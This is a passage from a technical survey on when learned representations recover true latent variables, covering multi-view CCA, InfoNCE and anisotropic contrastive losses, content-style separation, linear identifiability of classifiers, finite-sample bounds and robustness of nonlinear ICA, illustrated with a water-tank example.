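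Han and colleagues tested this with three simulated views, five shared latents and neural encoders. They measured the angle between the learned and true subspaces, averaged over directions. It was about 5 degrees for nonlinear CCA and two other objectives, including the contrastive loss InfoNCE, but over 30 degrees for Barlow Twins, which pushes the matrix of correlations between two views' outputs towards the identity. When they varied the correlations, the largest angle stayed high while the smallest correlation was below the square of the largest, and fell sharply once the smallest correlation exceeded that square. This supports the assumption about the correlations. The simulations provide less evidence about the removal of private directions, because all five directions in each view were shared.

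The average angle for nonlinear CCA was about 8 degrees on rendered images with 11 known factors. These factors lie on a discrete grid, so the data only approximate the Gaussian model.

Han and colleagues also bound the error from estimating the correlations with a finite sample, but only for encoders that are already fixed. The number of samples their bound requires grows with 1/gap², where the gap is at least the smallest correlation minus the square of the largest. Views that agree too closely can therefore be a disadvantage here too. If all correlations are 0.5, this lower limit on the gap is 0.25. If they are all 0.9, it is 0.09, and the guarantee requires almost eight times as many samples.

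### Shared factors without the Gaussian assumption

Karakasis and Saad describe two theorems that drop the Gaussian assumption but recover the shared latents only as a group, up to any invertible map. Both start from

xₖ = fₖ(s, cₖ)

where cₖ contains the latents private to view k. The theorem by Lyu and colleagues covers two views with smooth, invertible mixing and requires s, c₁ and c₂ to be independent of one another. Maximising the correlation between the shared outputs, with encoders that are invertible as a whole, recovers s up to an invertible map. If each encoder's shared and private outputs must also be independent, the private ones recover cₖ in the same sense.

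Karakasis and Sidiropoulos allow the private latents to depend on s, as long as the views are independent given s. Each view must determine s but not necessarily cₖ. The encoders must agree exactly, and their common output must reconstruct the views as well as possible. Agreement alone would permit an output that keeps only part of s. To rule this out, they assume that the mean values of the views given s, taken together, are an invertible function of s.

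These theorems apply to the whole distribution. On a finite sample, a flexible network can produce perfect agreement even when the views are unrelated. With 1,000 pairs and two outputs per view, the encoders could send both readings in each of 997 pairs to zero, and both readings in each of the other three pairs to its own corner of an equilateral triangle centred on zero. If the triangle is the right size, the outputs are uncorrelated, have unit variance and agree perfectly, even if the two views come from different tanks. Adding a reconstruction requirement does not solve the problem, because the networks can give each training pair its own code and memorise the corresponding readings. The analyst should therefore check agreement on held-out pairs.

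### Views that do not determine the latents

Several views together can sometimes reveal a set of latents that no single view contains in full. Suppose there are three latents, a, b and c, and three probes. The first probe responds to a and b, the second to b and c, and the third to a and c, so each pair of probes has exactly one latent in common. By the two-view theorem of Han and colleagues, the analyst can recover a noisy version of each latent, up to sign and scale, from the two probes that respond to it. She should compare the probes in pairs rather than look for what all three share, because no latent affects all three.

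In that example, each probe's readings still determine its own two noisy latents. The theory fails when the mixing functions are not invertible, as when one probe measures only conductivity and the other only the speed of sound. Without noise, the two views together are just the original pair of readings. Darmois's construction then applies as before, because splitting a record into separate views adds no information.

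With noise, the proof for the classifier fails because the optimal score no longer has one term per latent. If the first probe reports only s₁ + s₂, then for a given reading, warmer water must be less salty. Temperature and salinity are then dependent given x₁, so log p(x₂ | x₁) no longer splits into one term for each.

Ordinary instrument error causes a similar problem. It enters after the mixing, so an error in one reading generally changes the implied values of both latents. The theorems of *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* allow only errors that act on each latent separately.

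The theorems that Karakasis and Saad describe also require every view to determine the shared latents exactly. None of the results above covers arbitrary mixing of continuous latents when no view determines even a corrupted version of them. Such latents may still be identifiable. In the contamination example, three tests were enough to identify the parameters of the hidden-class model, though not the class of each sample.

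## Contrastive learning from positive pairs

People who train image models seldom have a second sensor, so they make a second version of each photograph by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. They train an encoder to give the two versions similar outputs and to give different photographs different ones. This is contrastive learning, and the two versions are a positive pair. In the tank, two readings from the same instruments a few seconds apart would also be a positive pair.

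Both members of a pair pass through the same mixing function, so one encoder can process both. Contrastive learning compares the two outputs with a fixed formula, such as a dot product, whereas the classifiers for noisy views use flexible networks. The formula implies an assumption about how the latents differ within a pair. When that assumption is right, the encoder can recover the latents up to a rotation, and sometimes up to order, sign and scale, but image augmentations often violate the assumption.

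### The InfoNCE loss

The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. For each reading x with partner x⁺, the analyst draws M other readings x₁⁻, …, x_M⁻ at random from the record. These are the negatives, and the encoder has to pick out the partner from among them:

L(h) = −E log { exp(h(x)·h(x⁺)/τ) / [exp(h(x)·h(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(h(x)·h(xᵢ⁻)/τ)] }

The constant τ is usually called the temperature, but it is unrelated to the water's temperature. The encoder's outputs normally all have the same length, so the dot product of two outputs depends only on the angle between them.

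Suppose the outputs have length 1 and τ = 0.5. If a reading's output has a dot product of 0.9 with its partner's output and 0.5, 0 and −0.8 with the outputs of three negatives, the partner gets a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. An encoder that gave every reading the same output would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39.

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, an encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss inverts the mixing function up to a rotation or reflection. Researchers had often justified this loss as a way to maximise the mutual information between the two views, but the paper points out that this explanation is doubtful because tighter bounds on mutual information can produce worse features.

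### From the loss to a rotation

The theorem assumes that the latents form a vector s of length 1, uniformly distributed over the sphere in N dimensions. The partner's latents follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian wrapped around the sphere:

p(s⁺ | s) = exp(κ s·s⁺)/C

A larger κ puts the partner closer to s. Finally, the mixing function f must be smooth and injective. The direction of a current in the tank lies on a sphere, unlike temperature and salinity. In two dimensions it is a point on a circle, and with κ = 10 the current typically turns by a little under 20 degrees between the two readings.

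Write g(s) = h(f(s)) for the encoder's output as a function of the true latents. The proof has three steps.

**The loss becomes a cross-entropy.** As the number of negatives grows, their sum approaches M times an average over all latents. A result by Wang and Isola then gives

L(h) − log M → −E[g(s)·g(s⁺)]/τ + E log E⁻[exp(g(s)·g(s⁻)/τ)]

where E⁻ averages over random latents s⁻. The first term rewards similar outputs within pairs, and the second rewards outputs that are spread out. Because the latents are uniform, the average in the second term is an integral over the sphere divided by its area |S|. Combining the terms gives

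L(h) − log M + log |S| → −E log q(s⁺ | s), with q(s⁺ | s) = exp(g(s)·g(s⁺)/τ)/C_g(s)

Here C_g(s) makes q integrate to one. The right side is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners, p, and the distribution q that the encoder implies. It is lowest when q equals p.

**The best encoder preserves similarity.** Zimmermann and colleagues let the encoder's outputs have length √(τκ), which a learnable scale at the end of the network can provide. With s⁺ = s, the exponents in p and q both equal κ, so the normalising constants C and C_g(s) must be equal too. They cancel for every other pair, which leaves

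g(s)·g(s⁺)/τ = κ s·s⁺

The angle between any two outputs is therefore the same as the angle between the true latents.

**Maps that preserve similarity on the sphere are rotations or reflections.** Zimmermann and colleagues prove this by differentiating the last equation twice, but one can also do it without calculus. Rescale the outputs to length 1, and let e₁, …, e_N be perpendicular unit vectors. Their images g(e₁), …, g(e_N) are also perpendicular unit vectors, because g preserves dot products. The component of g(s) along g(eᵢ) is g(s)·g(eᵢ), which equals s·eᵢ, the ith coordinate sᵢ. Therefore

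g(s) = s₁g(e₁) + … + s_N g(e_N)

This is a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. For the current, the estimated direction is offset by an unknown fixed angle, and clockwise and counterclockwise may be swapped. The analyst can tell how far the current has turned between any two readings, but not which way is north.

Even a perfect encoder can have a loss well above zero, because some of the negatives happen to be close to s. With κ = 10 on the circle and a large number of negatives, its loss is about log M − 1.54. A constant encoder's loss is about log M, so training can reduce the loss by only about 1.54.

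The uniform distribution is important because, as with the earlier classifiers, the best score is a log density ratio. It equals log p(s⁺ | s) − log p(s⁺), plus any function of s alone. When the latents are uniform, p(s⁺) is constant and a dot product can represent the score exactly. If some directions were more common, log p(s⁺) would vary, and a dot product of fixed-length outputs might not be able to represent it.

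### Latents in a box

Zimmermann and colleagues extend the result to latents that are uniform on a convex body, a closed and bounded region without dents or holes. Temperature and salinity qualify if each varies independently and uniformly over its own range, because the possible states then fill a rectangle. The partner's density now falls with distance:

p(s⁺ | s) = exp(−λδ(s⁺, s))/C(s)

The distance δ can come from any norm, and the loss replaces each dot product with the negative distance between the two outputs. The best encoder again makes q equal p. The distance from a state to itself is zero, so setting s⁺ = s again shows that the normalising constants are equal. The best encoder therefore preserves distances up to a constant factor. Mankiewicz (1972) showed that a distance-preserving map from one convex body onto another is affine.

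The ambiguity depends on which distance describes the pairs. Consider the family

δ(s⁺, s) = Σᵢ |sᵢ⁺ − sᵢ|^p, with p ≥ 1

With p = 2, the partners are Gaussian and δ is the squared Euclidean distance, which every rotation preserves. With p = 1, the partners have Laplace distributions, and most rotations change δ.

To see why, suppose temperature changes by a and salinity by b within a pair. An affine encoder's outputs change by m₁₁a + m₁₂b and m₂₁a + m₂₂b. If the encoder preserves the distance with p = 1, then

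|m₁₁a + m₁₂b| + |m₂₁a + m₂₂b| = |a| + |b| for all a and b

The right side has creases only where a = 0 or b = 0. The left side has a crease wherever one of the outputs does not change. Each crease on the left must therefore lie along an axis, so each output depends on only one latent, multiplied by 1 or −1.

A picture helps for other values of p. The changes at distance 1 from zero form a circle when p = 2, a diamond when p = 1 and a square with rounded corners when p = 3. A circle fits onto itself after any turn, but the other two shapes fit only after quarter turns and reflections. Li and So proved in 1994 that the same holds in any number of dimensions. For every p ≥ 1 other than 2, then, the encoder recovers the latents up to order, sign and one shared scale. (A change of sign may come with a shift, since flipping a latent that runs from 0 to 1 gives one minus that latent.)

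As in the video model of Klindt and colleagues, this guarantee is stronger than component-wise recovery because the loss assumes a particular shape for the changes within a pair.

### Ten simulated latents

Zimmermann and colleagues tested these results in 2021 with ten latents and a random neural network with three hidden layers as the mixing function. When the latents were uniform on a sphere and the positive pairs followed the distribution the loss assumes, the encoder's R² was 0.994, compared with 0.997 for a network trained on the true latents and 0.67 for the raw observations.

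R² was also at least 0.98 under every listed mismatch with the theorem's assumptions. These included pairs with Gaussian or Laplace changes on the sphere, the wrong value of κ, latents in a box with an encoder that had no fixed range, and non-uniform latents. The theorem does not predict these results. They suggest that recovery up to an affine map does not depend on the exact form of the assumptions, at least for mixing functions like these.

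Separating the individual latents was less robust. The latents in the table are uniformly distributed in a box, and an exponent of 3 means p = 3 in the formula above.

| Changes within pairs | Changes the loss assumes | Encoder's range | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | Box | 0.986 |
| Exponent 3 | Exponent 3 | Box | 0.999 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Box | 0.998 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | Box | 0.998 |
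| Laplace | Laplace | Unbounded | 0.986 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Unbounded | 0.583 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | Unbounded | 0.597 |
| Gaussian | Exponent 3 | Unbounded | 0.438 |

The raw observations had an MCC of 0.466, so the encoder in the last row did slightly worse than no encoder at all.

The box explains why Gaussian pairs did not prevent recovery of the latents in the third row. Rotating a square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which does not fit into a square of the same size. If the encoder's outputs must fill a box, the only possible rotations are those that swap latents or flip their signs. With an unbounded encoder and a Gaussian loss, rotating the outputs does not change the loss, so training cannot identify the true axes, even when the pairs contain enough information to do so, as in the row with Laplace changes and a score of 0.597.

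An analyst who only needs features for a later linear predictor therefore doesn't need to choose the loss carefully. But an analyst who wants a single output to track temperature needs to know either the shape of the latents' range or what kind of change occurs within pairs.

One mismatch did reduce R² sharply. Zimmermann and colleagues made the latents increasingly non-uniform by concentrating them around one point of the sphere or around the centre of the box. R² stayed high at first, but fell once the latents were more concentrated than the distribution of partners around a given state, because the encoder could then no longer distinguish positive pairs from negatives.

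For example, suppose the tank's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees over the whole record, and the partner's temperature equals the first one plus an independent change with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The two temperatures have a correlation of only 0.20. Knowing one explains 4 per cent of the variance of the other, so encoding temperature would barely reduce the loss. If the change had a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the correlation would be 0.71.

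### Rendered images and street scenes

Zimmermann and colleagues built a data set called 3DIdent to test whether the theory carries over to images. It contains 250,000 rendered pictures of a teapot, each determined by ten numbers: the teapot's position and rotation, the colours of the teapot, the ground and a spotlight, and the spotlight's position. These latents are distributed uniformly in a box. For most of the experiments, they formed pairs by choosing a point near one picture's latents and taking the existing picture whose latents were closest to that point.

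| How they made the pairs | Encoder's range and similarity | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes in the latents | Box, Gaussian | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Laplace changes in the latents | Box, Gaussian | 0.969 | 0.984 |
| Gaussian changes in the latents | Unbounded, Gaussian | 0.964 | 0.549 |
| Gaussian changes in the latents | Sphere, dot product | 0.657 | 0.424 |
| Cropping and recolouring the image | Sphere, dot product | 0.455 | 0.463 |

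A linear regression on the raw pixels had an R² of only 0.05, so recovering the latents depended far more on the encoder here than in the simulations. The first three rows repeat the earlier pattern, with a high R² throughout and a low MCC when nothing fixes the rotation.

The last two rows use the version of InfoNCE most common in practice, and their scores are much lower. One reason is that a ten-dimensional output vector of fixed length has only nine degrees of freedom, so it cannot represent ten latents that vary freely in a box. Replacing the controlled pairs with ordinary image augmentations lowered R² by a further 0.2. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a larger mismatch between the changes the augmentations cause and those the loss assumes.

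For natural motion, Zimmermann and colleagues used KITTI Masks, the pedestrian outlines that Klindt and colleagues extracted from street scenes, with nearby frames as positive pairs. With frames 0.05 seconds apart on average, an unbounded encoder had an MCC of 0.77 when the loss assumed that changes follow a Laplace distribution and 0.58 when it assumed a Gaussian. This difference is expected if most changes are small and a few are large. The generative model of Klindt and colleagues scored 0.66 on these frames. With frames 0.15 seconds apart, it scored 0.80 and the contrastive encoder with the Laplace loss scored 0.79. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the generative model's decoder was not expressive enough for frames that are almost identical.

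### How real augmentations differ

The von Mises–Fisher distribution treats all directions alike, so every latent changes by a similar amount within a pair. Real augmentations change some latents much more than others. Blurring a photograph moderately changes its sharpness but not the species of the animal in it, while a tight crop can completely change the animal's apparent position and size. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that this mismatch partly explains why contrastive encoders lose information in practice, despite the theorem.

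They replace the distribution of partners with one that has a separate parameter for each latent:

p(s⁺ | s) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Λᵢ(sᵢ⁺ − sᵢ)²)

A large Λᵢ means that latent i hardly changes. Rusak and colleagues' loss, AnInfoNCE, uses the same weighted distance between the encoder's outputs and learns the weights during training. The latents must still be uniformly distributed on a sphere. Under these assumptions, they prove that the encoder can mix only latents with equal Λᵢ, and only by a rotation or reflection. If all the Λᵢ differ, only the order and signs of the latents remain unknown.

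If two latents have Λ₁ = 5 and Λ₂ = 25, a change of 0.1 in the first adds 0.05 to the weighted distance, and the same change in the second adds 0.25. After a 45-degree rotation, either change would add 0.15, so the rotated outputs cannot reproduce the distances. Similarly, unequal noise variances separated Gaussian latents in the linear model for brain recordings.

The theorem also covers hard negatives, which are chosen to resemble x. If the negatives have their own parameters Λᵢ⁻, the loss depends on the difference Λᵢ − Λᵢ⁻, which must not be zero for any latent. If it were zero, the negatives would be exactly as close to x in that latent as x's partner is, and the latent would not help distinguish the negatives from the partner. Training on several sets of augmentations at once can narrow the ambiguity further, because two latents with equal parameters under one set may have different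 parameters under another.

When the pairs followed the assumed distribution, AnInfoNCE recovered the latents better than ordinary InfoNCE. In simulations with ten latents, five of which changed more than the others, AnInfoNCE recovered both groups, while InfoNCE had an R² of about zero for the five that changed more. Rusak and colleagues also used a decoder trained on handwritten digits as the mixing function and gave each latent its own Λᵢ, spread evenly from 5 to 50. In that experiment, R² was 0.997 with AnInfoNCE and 0.774 with InfoNCE.

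The latents of real photographs are unknown, so the experiments on them tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the features which augmentations an image had undergone. Guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy rose from 58 per cent with InfoNCE to 81 per cent with AnInfoNCE, but accuracy at recognising the object in the photograph fell from 91 to 88 per cent. On the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy on augmentations rose from 74 to 79 per cent, and accuracy on objects fell from 68 to 59 per cent.

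These figures come from an intermediate layer. The theorem concerns the final outputs, but practitioners usually discard the last few layers because the earlier features work better. At the final outputs on ImageNet, InfoNCE's accuracy on augmentations was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. The final outputs therefore do not contain all the latents, so this cannot be why these networks are useful for recognising objects.

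Better recovery does not always make features less useful, though. When Rusak and colleagues generated digit pairs from known latents, AnInfoNCE had an R² of 1 with no loss of classification accuracy. When they made the pairs with ordinary augmentations instead and changed nothing else, R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.34 for InfoNCE, and classification accuracy was three points lower than with InfoNCE. They also found that the augmentations changed the latents of a generative model trained on the digits in ways that did not follow the assumed distribution. For some latents, the changes had two separate peaks, and they know of no theorem that covers such pairs.

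AnInfoNCE showed a similar pattern on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images with seven kinds of object and ten other known factors. With several augmentations combined, it recovered the factors better but classified the objects less accurately. With a single augmentation, it did better on both. For random colour changes, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.56 and object classification accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent. This is of limited practical help, because an encoder trained on CIFAR10 with only these colour changes classified just 49 per cent of objects correctly.

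On Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE did not achieve the linear recovery that the theorem guarantees, even when the pairs were made directly from the latents. A nonlinear regression on its outputs predicted the factors with an R² of 0.94, but a linear one reached only 0.38, so the outputs encoded the factors nonlinearly.

### Pairs that hold some latents fixed

An augmentation may leave some latents unchanged. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) calls these latents "content" and calls those that can change "style". It proves that the encoder can recover the content as a block, up to an invertible map. The proof allows the latents to depend on one another and the content to influence the style.

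Suppose each pair consists of two readings, taken before and after a burst of heating too brief to affect the salinity. The encoder has one output, which must be equal within pairs and spread as evenly as possible over the whole record. If the output depended on temperature, it would differ within some pairs, so it can depend only on salinity. A constant output would be equal within pairs but not spread out. A smooth output that rose and then fell with salinity would not be spread evenly either, because its values would bunch up at the turning point. The output must therefore be an invertible function of salinity.

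InfoNCE approximates this combination of agreement and even spread. If two latents are unchanged, however, the encoder could return any invertible mixture of them, and the objective does not require it to keep any information about the temperature.

Separating the latents requires different pairs to share different latents. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images that share some factors but not others, without assuming that the shared factors or their number are known. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same model as a random intervention in which a random subset of the factors gets new values and the rest stay the same. The theory assumes that the number of factors that change is constant, although a further strategy handles a varying number.

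If only one latent changes in each pair, requiring exactly one output to change rules out outputs such as s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, because warming the water changes both. This would fail if temperature and salinity always changed together. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that earlier work with randomly shared latents assumes the latents are independent and that any of them may change. Their theorem needs neither assumption, but it does not separate the latents within the content.

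### Agreement between trained models

Everything so far relates the encoder's outputs to the true latents, which requires assumptions about how the data arose. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, make no such assumptions and ask only whether two trained models agree with each other. Their theorem covers any model that chooses among candidates y with probability

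p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·w(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·w(y′))

where the sum runs over all the candidates y′, and w(y) is a vector that the model learns for each of them. Ordinary classifiers have this form, with one weight vector per class. So do language models such as GPT-2, where x is the text so far and y is the next word or word fragment, and many contrastive methods.

Suppose two models with features h and h′ give the same probabilities. Taking the log odds between candidates a and b cancels the sums:

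(w(a) − w(b))·h(x) = (w′(a) − w′(b))·h′(x)

Each pair of candidates gives one linear equation. If the models have ten features, and ten pairs have linearly independent difference vectors in each model, then h′(x) = Ah(x) for some invertible matrix A. A classifier with ten features therefore needs at least 11 classes to meet this condition.

This shows that the models agree with each other, but not that they recover the latent variables. For example, if the labels' log odds were proportional to the cube of the tank's temperature, two classifiers with one feature each would both learn that cube, up to a constant factor, and would agree perfectly. But the cube is not a linear function of the temperature, and neither model would contain any information about salinity.

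Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem by applying CCA to the features of separately trained models. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, the models' features came to match almost exactly up to a linear map. For a contrastive method trained on CIFAR10, the match improved with more data and larger networks. They also compared four published versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layer matched more closely across versions than three earlier layers did.

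This fits the theorem, which concerns the last layer, but it is not a direct test. The theorem requires models to have the same number of features and assign identical probabilities to text, and the four versions differ in both.

Reizinger and colleagues add the assumptions about the data needed to recover the latents. They assume, as in their result for class labels, that the latents have length 1 and cluster around a direction for each class. They begin with DIET, a self-supervised method that gives every training image its own label. All augmented versions of an image keep its label, and the network learns to predict the label with the usual cross-entropy loss.

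At the optimum, two images of the same class have the same weight vector, although the network is not given the class. Their latents come from the same cluster, so the augmented versions have the same distribution under both labels. The weight vectors therefore recover the cluster directions, and the features recover the true latents, up to a rotation or reflection and a scale if the weight vectors must have length 1, or up to a general linear map if they can have any length. Supervised classification is the special case in which images of the same class share a label from the start.

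This theory fits practice better than the theorem for InfoNCE because it assumes clustered data instead of uniform latents and applies to the features before the final layer, which are the ones people keep. However, it depends on the shape of the clusters, and agreement between training runs is not evidence about that shape. By the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, two classifiers with the same probabilities and enough classes would agree up to a linear map even if the data contained no such clusters.

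## Finite data, broken assumptions and real recordings

The theorems in the earlier sections compare models that fit infinite data exactly, under assumptions that hold exactly. In practice, an analyst has a few thousand readings, a network that fits them approximately, and assumptions that are at best nearly true. Any of these can leave the latents mixed even though the theorem is correct.

### How the error depends on the sample size

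Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived what they believe is the first finite-sample bound for the classifier of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, which learns to tell true pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones. Let v(y) again be the true latents as functions of the encoder's outputs y. In the proof for infinite data, the mixed derivatives ∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ and the products (∂ⱼvᵢ)(∂ₖvᵢ) are all zero. With finite data they need not be, and Lyu and Fu bound the mixed derivatives. For D latents, N independent samples and any two outputs j and k, with probability at least 1 − δ,

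E Σᵢ (∂ⱼ∂ₖvᵢ)² ≤ K · [D C (e^(α/2) + e^(−α/2)) / σ²] · √(R + ν + α√(log(1/δ)/N))

where K is a constant and the other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Complexity of the networks, which grows with their depth and weights and shrinks as 1/√N |
| ν | Extra loss of the best score the networks can represent, compared with the ideal score |
| α | Upper limit on the size of the networks' score |
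| σ | Smallest singular value of the matrix of difference vectors in the variability assumption, for the best choice of values of u |
| C | Upper limit on the fourth derivatives of the error in the score |

If the networks can represent the ideal score, ν is zero and the bound falls as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The rate is slow because training controls the error in the score, while separation depends on the score's second derivatives. Estimating a second derivative involves comparing values a distance t apart and dividing by t², which magnifies any error when t is small. When t is large, changes in curvature add a second error that grows as t². The best choice of t turns a score error of size e into a derivative error of about √e.

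The bound depends on the diversity of u through σ. If every change in a mean or an inverse variance in the earlier example with five hours were a tenth as large, σ would be a tenth as large and the bound 100 times as large. With everything else equal, it would take 100 million times as many samples to compensate. The actual error may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the bound suggests that an analyst gains more from varying the conditions strongly than from recording for longer.

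The bound also grows roughly as e^(α/2), a factor of 148 for α = 10 and 22,000 for α = 20. This happens because a substantial error in the score hardly changes the loss when scores are large. Easily predicted labels are a problem for the same reason.

Zero mixed derivatives do not guarantee that the latents are separated, although Lyu and Fu state that they do. For example, y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂ have zero mixed derivatives, but each depends on both outputs. However, their proof also solves for the products of first derivatives in the same system of equations, so a similar bound should apply to those products, which rule out such mixtures when they are zero. The theorem also requires an invertible encoder and training that reaches the lowest possible loss on the sample.

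A larger network reduces ν but increases R, so there should be a best network size for a given sample size. Lyu and Fu found this pattern in 2022 with two simulated latents and five time frames, the fewest the theory allows. With 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as they widened the layers from 4 to 64 units and declined beyond that. On recordings from 14 scalp electrodes, the error in predicting whether a person's eyes were open also rose once the layers had more than 128 units. These results support the trade-off, but two sample sizes are too few to test the rate, and the electrode data have no known latents for checking separation.

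### A claimed faster rate

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, a preprint from April 2026, claims a much better result. It defines the error as ε = 1 − MCC and the diversity Δ as the smallest KL divergence between the latents' distributions at two values of u. For d latents, it claims that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

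Halving the error would then take only four times as many samples. Neither the proof nor the experiments support this.

The proof requires the excess loss to fall as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. It derives this rate from an inequality, but the last step drops a term proportional to √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that term is 0.032 times a constant, whereas d/n is 0.001.

The condition Δ > 0 is also too weak. It requires only that every value of u gives the latents a different distribution, and the preprint wrongly presents it as the identifiability condition of Hyvärinen and colleagues. Gaussian latents can satisfy it when only their means depend on u, but a rotation of those latents remains undetermined. With two such latents, MCC could stay at 0.71 no matter how many samples the analyst collected. The preprint uses this kind of latent to prove its lower bound.

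Its account of earlier work has errors too. It describes the dependence on diversity as new, although Lyu and Fu's bound already depends on diversity through σ. It also gives their rate as 1/√n, but that is their rate for the squared error in the score, and their rate for separating the latents is slower.

In the preprint's simulations, the error should have fallen as n^(−1/2). The best of 15 training configurations had an exponent of −0.0014, so going from 500 to 10,000 samples reduced the error by about 0.4 per cent instead of 78 per cent. The preprint attributes this to imperfect optimisation, but its experimental results are also inconsistent. With d = 10 and Δ = 1, 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 in one experiment, but the error was between 0.53 and 0.65 in another. The preprint's rule of thumb of 500d/Δ samples is therefore not a reliable basis for planning a study.

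### Models that fit almost equally well

A model trained on finite data matches the true distribution only approximately. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two classifiers have exactly the same probabilities, and their features and weight vectors are varied enough, then their features agree up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this result does not extend to probabilities that are only nearly the same. The average KL divergence between two such models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their features.

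Suppose a classifier with two features predicts which of six tanks a reading came from. Its six weight vectors have length 20 and are spaced 60 degrees apart. Each reading's features have length 1 and point in the direction of the correct tank's weight vector. The classifier then assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the correct tank and 0.00005 to each of the two tanks with neighbouring weight vectors.

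A second classifier is identical except that tanks 1 and 2 have swapped places on the circle, along with the features of their readings. It is just as accurate and confident, and the average KL divergence between the two classifiers is 0.0006. Yet no linear map takes one set of features to the other. Such a map would have to leave tanks 3 and 4 where they are, which in two dimensions fixes every point, so it could not move tank 1.

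The KL divergence is small because it weights each difference in log probability by the probability itself. For a reading from tank 1, the log odds of tank 6 against tank 1 are −10 in the first classifier and −30 in the second. Both classifiers give tank 6 almost no probability, so this difference adds very little to the divergence. The identifiability proof, however, uses every log odds equally. In a similar construction by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the weight vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of features never exceeded 0.001.

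If every input has only one correct label, two classifiers can both have a loss close to zero and still have very different features. The problem would be much smaller if every label had a probability of at least, say, 5 per cent for every input, because a small divergence between the classifiers' predictions would then force their log odds to be close. Confident image classifiers are far from meeting this condition, and so are language models when only a few next words are plausible.

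Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models that does imply similar features when it is small. It compares the two models' log probabilities after dividing them by the standard deviation of the log odds against a reference label. The distance is essentially the largest standard deviation of the remaining difference, taken either over inputs for one label or over labels for one input. If this distance is at most ε and the models have M features, the dissimilarity between the features, after suitable linear maps, is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity is 0 for features that agree up to a rotation and a rescaling, and it cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two features and 0.0005 for 1,000.

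Trained networks did not come close enough for the bound to be useful. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with two features on CIFAR10. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The distance between them was about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2. The KL divergence was also large, at about 1.1, so the two runs are not an example of nearly equal distributions. They do show that networks with similar performance can differ by the kind of rearrangement in the proof. However, two features leave unusually little room for ten classes, and networks with more features may have fewer such alternatives.

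In simulations with two features, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar features. Roeder and colleagues had seen a similar trend with larger networks and more data. No theorem yet explains this trend, so it is an observation about training rather than a consequence of identifiability.

### Mixing functions just outside the assumed class

The assumptions about f may also be slightly wrong. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show that, depending on the theorem, such an error can be harmless or can invalidate the theorem's conclusion.

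The harmless case concerns functions that nearly preserve distances locally. Let Θ(f) measure how far the Jacobian of f and its inverse are from rotations, averaged in a suitable sense over the latents' range. If the latents are independent, non-Gaussian and bounded, and meet some further conditions, then for small Θ(f) the analyst can obtain estimates with

MCC ≥ 1 − C Θ(f)²

for some constant C. She first considers every model that reproduces the distribution of the readings and picks the one whose inverse comes closest to preserving distances. Since a map that is close to a rotation near every point is also close to a single rotation overall, the chosen model's latents are almost a linear mixture of the true ones, and linear ICA does the rest.

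That last step is useful by itself, because few instruments are exactly linear. Suppose x = As + ηh(s), where h is nonlinear and η is small. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that linear ICA can still recover the latents with an MCC of at least 1 − C′η², for another constant C′. The bound depends on η² because a small error uncorrelated with a latent has little effect on the correlation. If the error's standard deviation is η times the latent's, the correlation is 1/√(1 + η²), which is 0.995 for η = 0.1 and 0.958 for η = 0.3. The result requires more than non-Gaussian latents. For a version of ICA based on fourth powers, each latent must also have nonzero excess kurtosis.

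Other identifiability results are brittle, including the theorem of Kivva and colleagues for piecewise affine functions and similar results for polynomials. Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with two Gaussian latents and a piecewise affine f that approximates a rotation by an angle depending on the radius. When they started a VAE at the true solution, training moved it to an ordinary rotation of the observations, because the true solution fitted hardly any better and the VAE was biased towards simple functions.

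The constants C and C′ in the positive results are unknown, finding the model closest to preserving distances is a hard optimisation problem, and the proofs assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the readings exactly. This last assumption is essential when there are more instruments than latents, because a theorem by John Nash implies that exact local isometries can approximate any smooth surface of readings. With noisy data, the analyst would therefore need a further penalty, for example on sharp bends.

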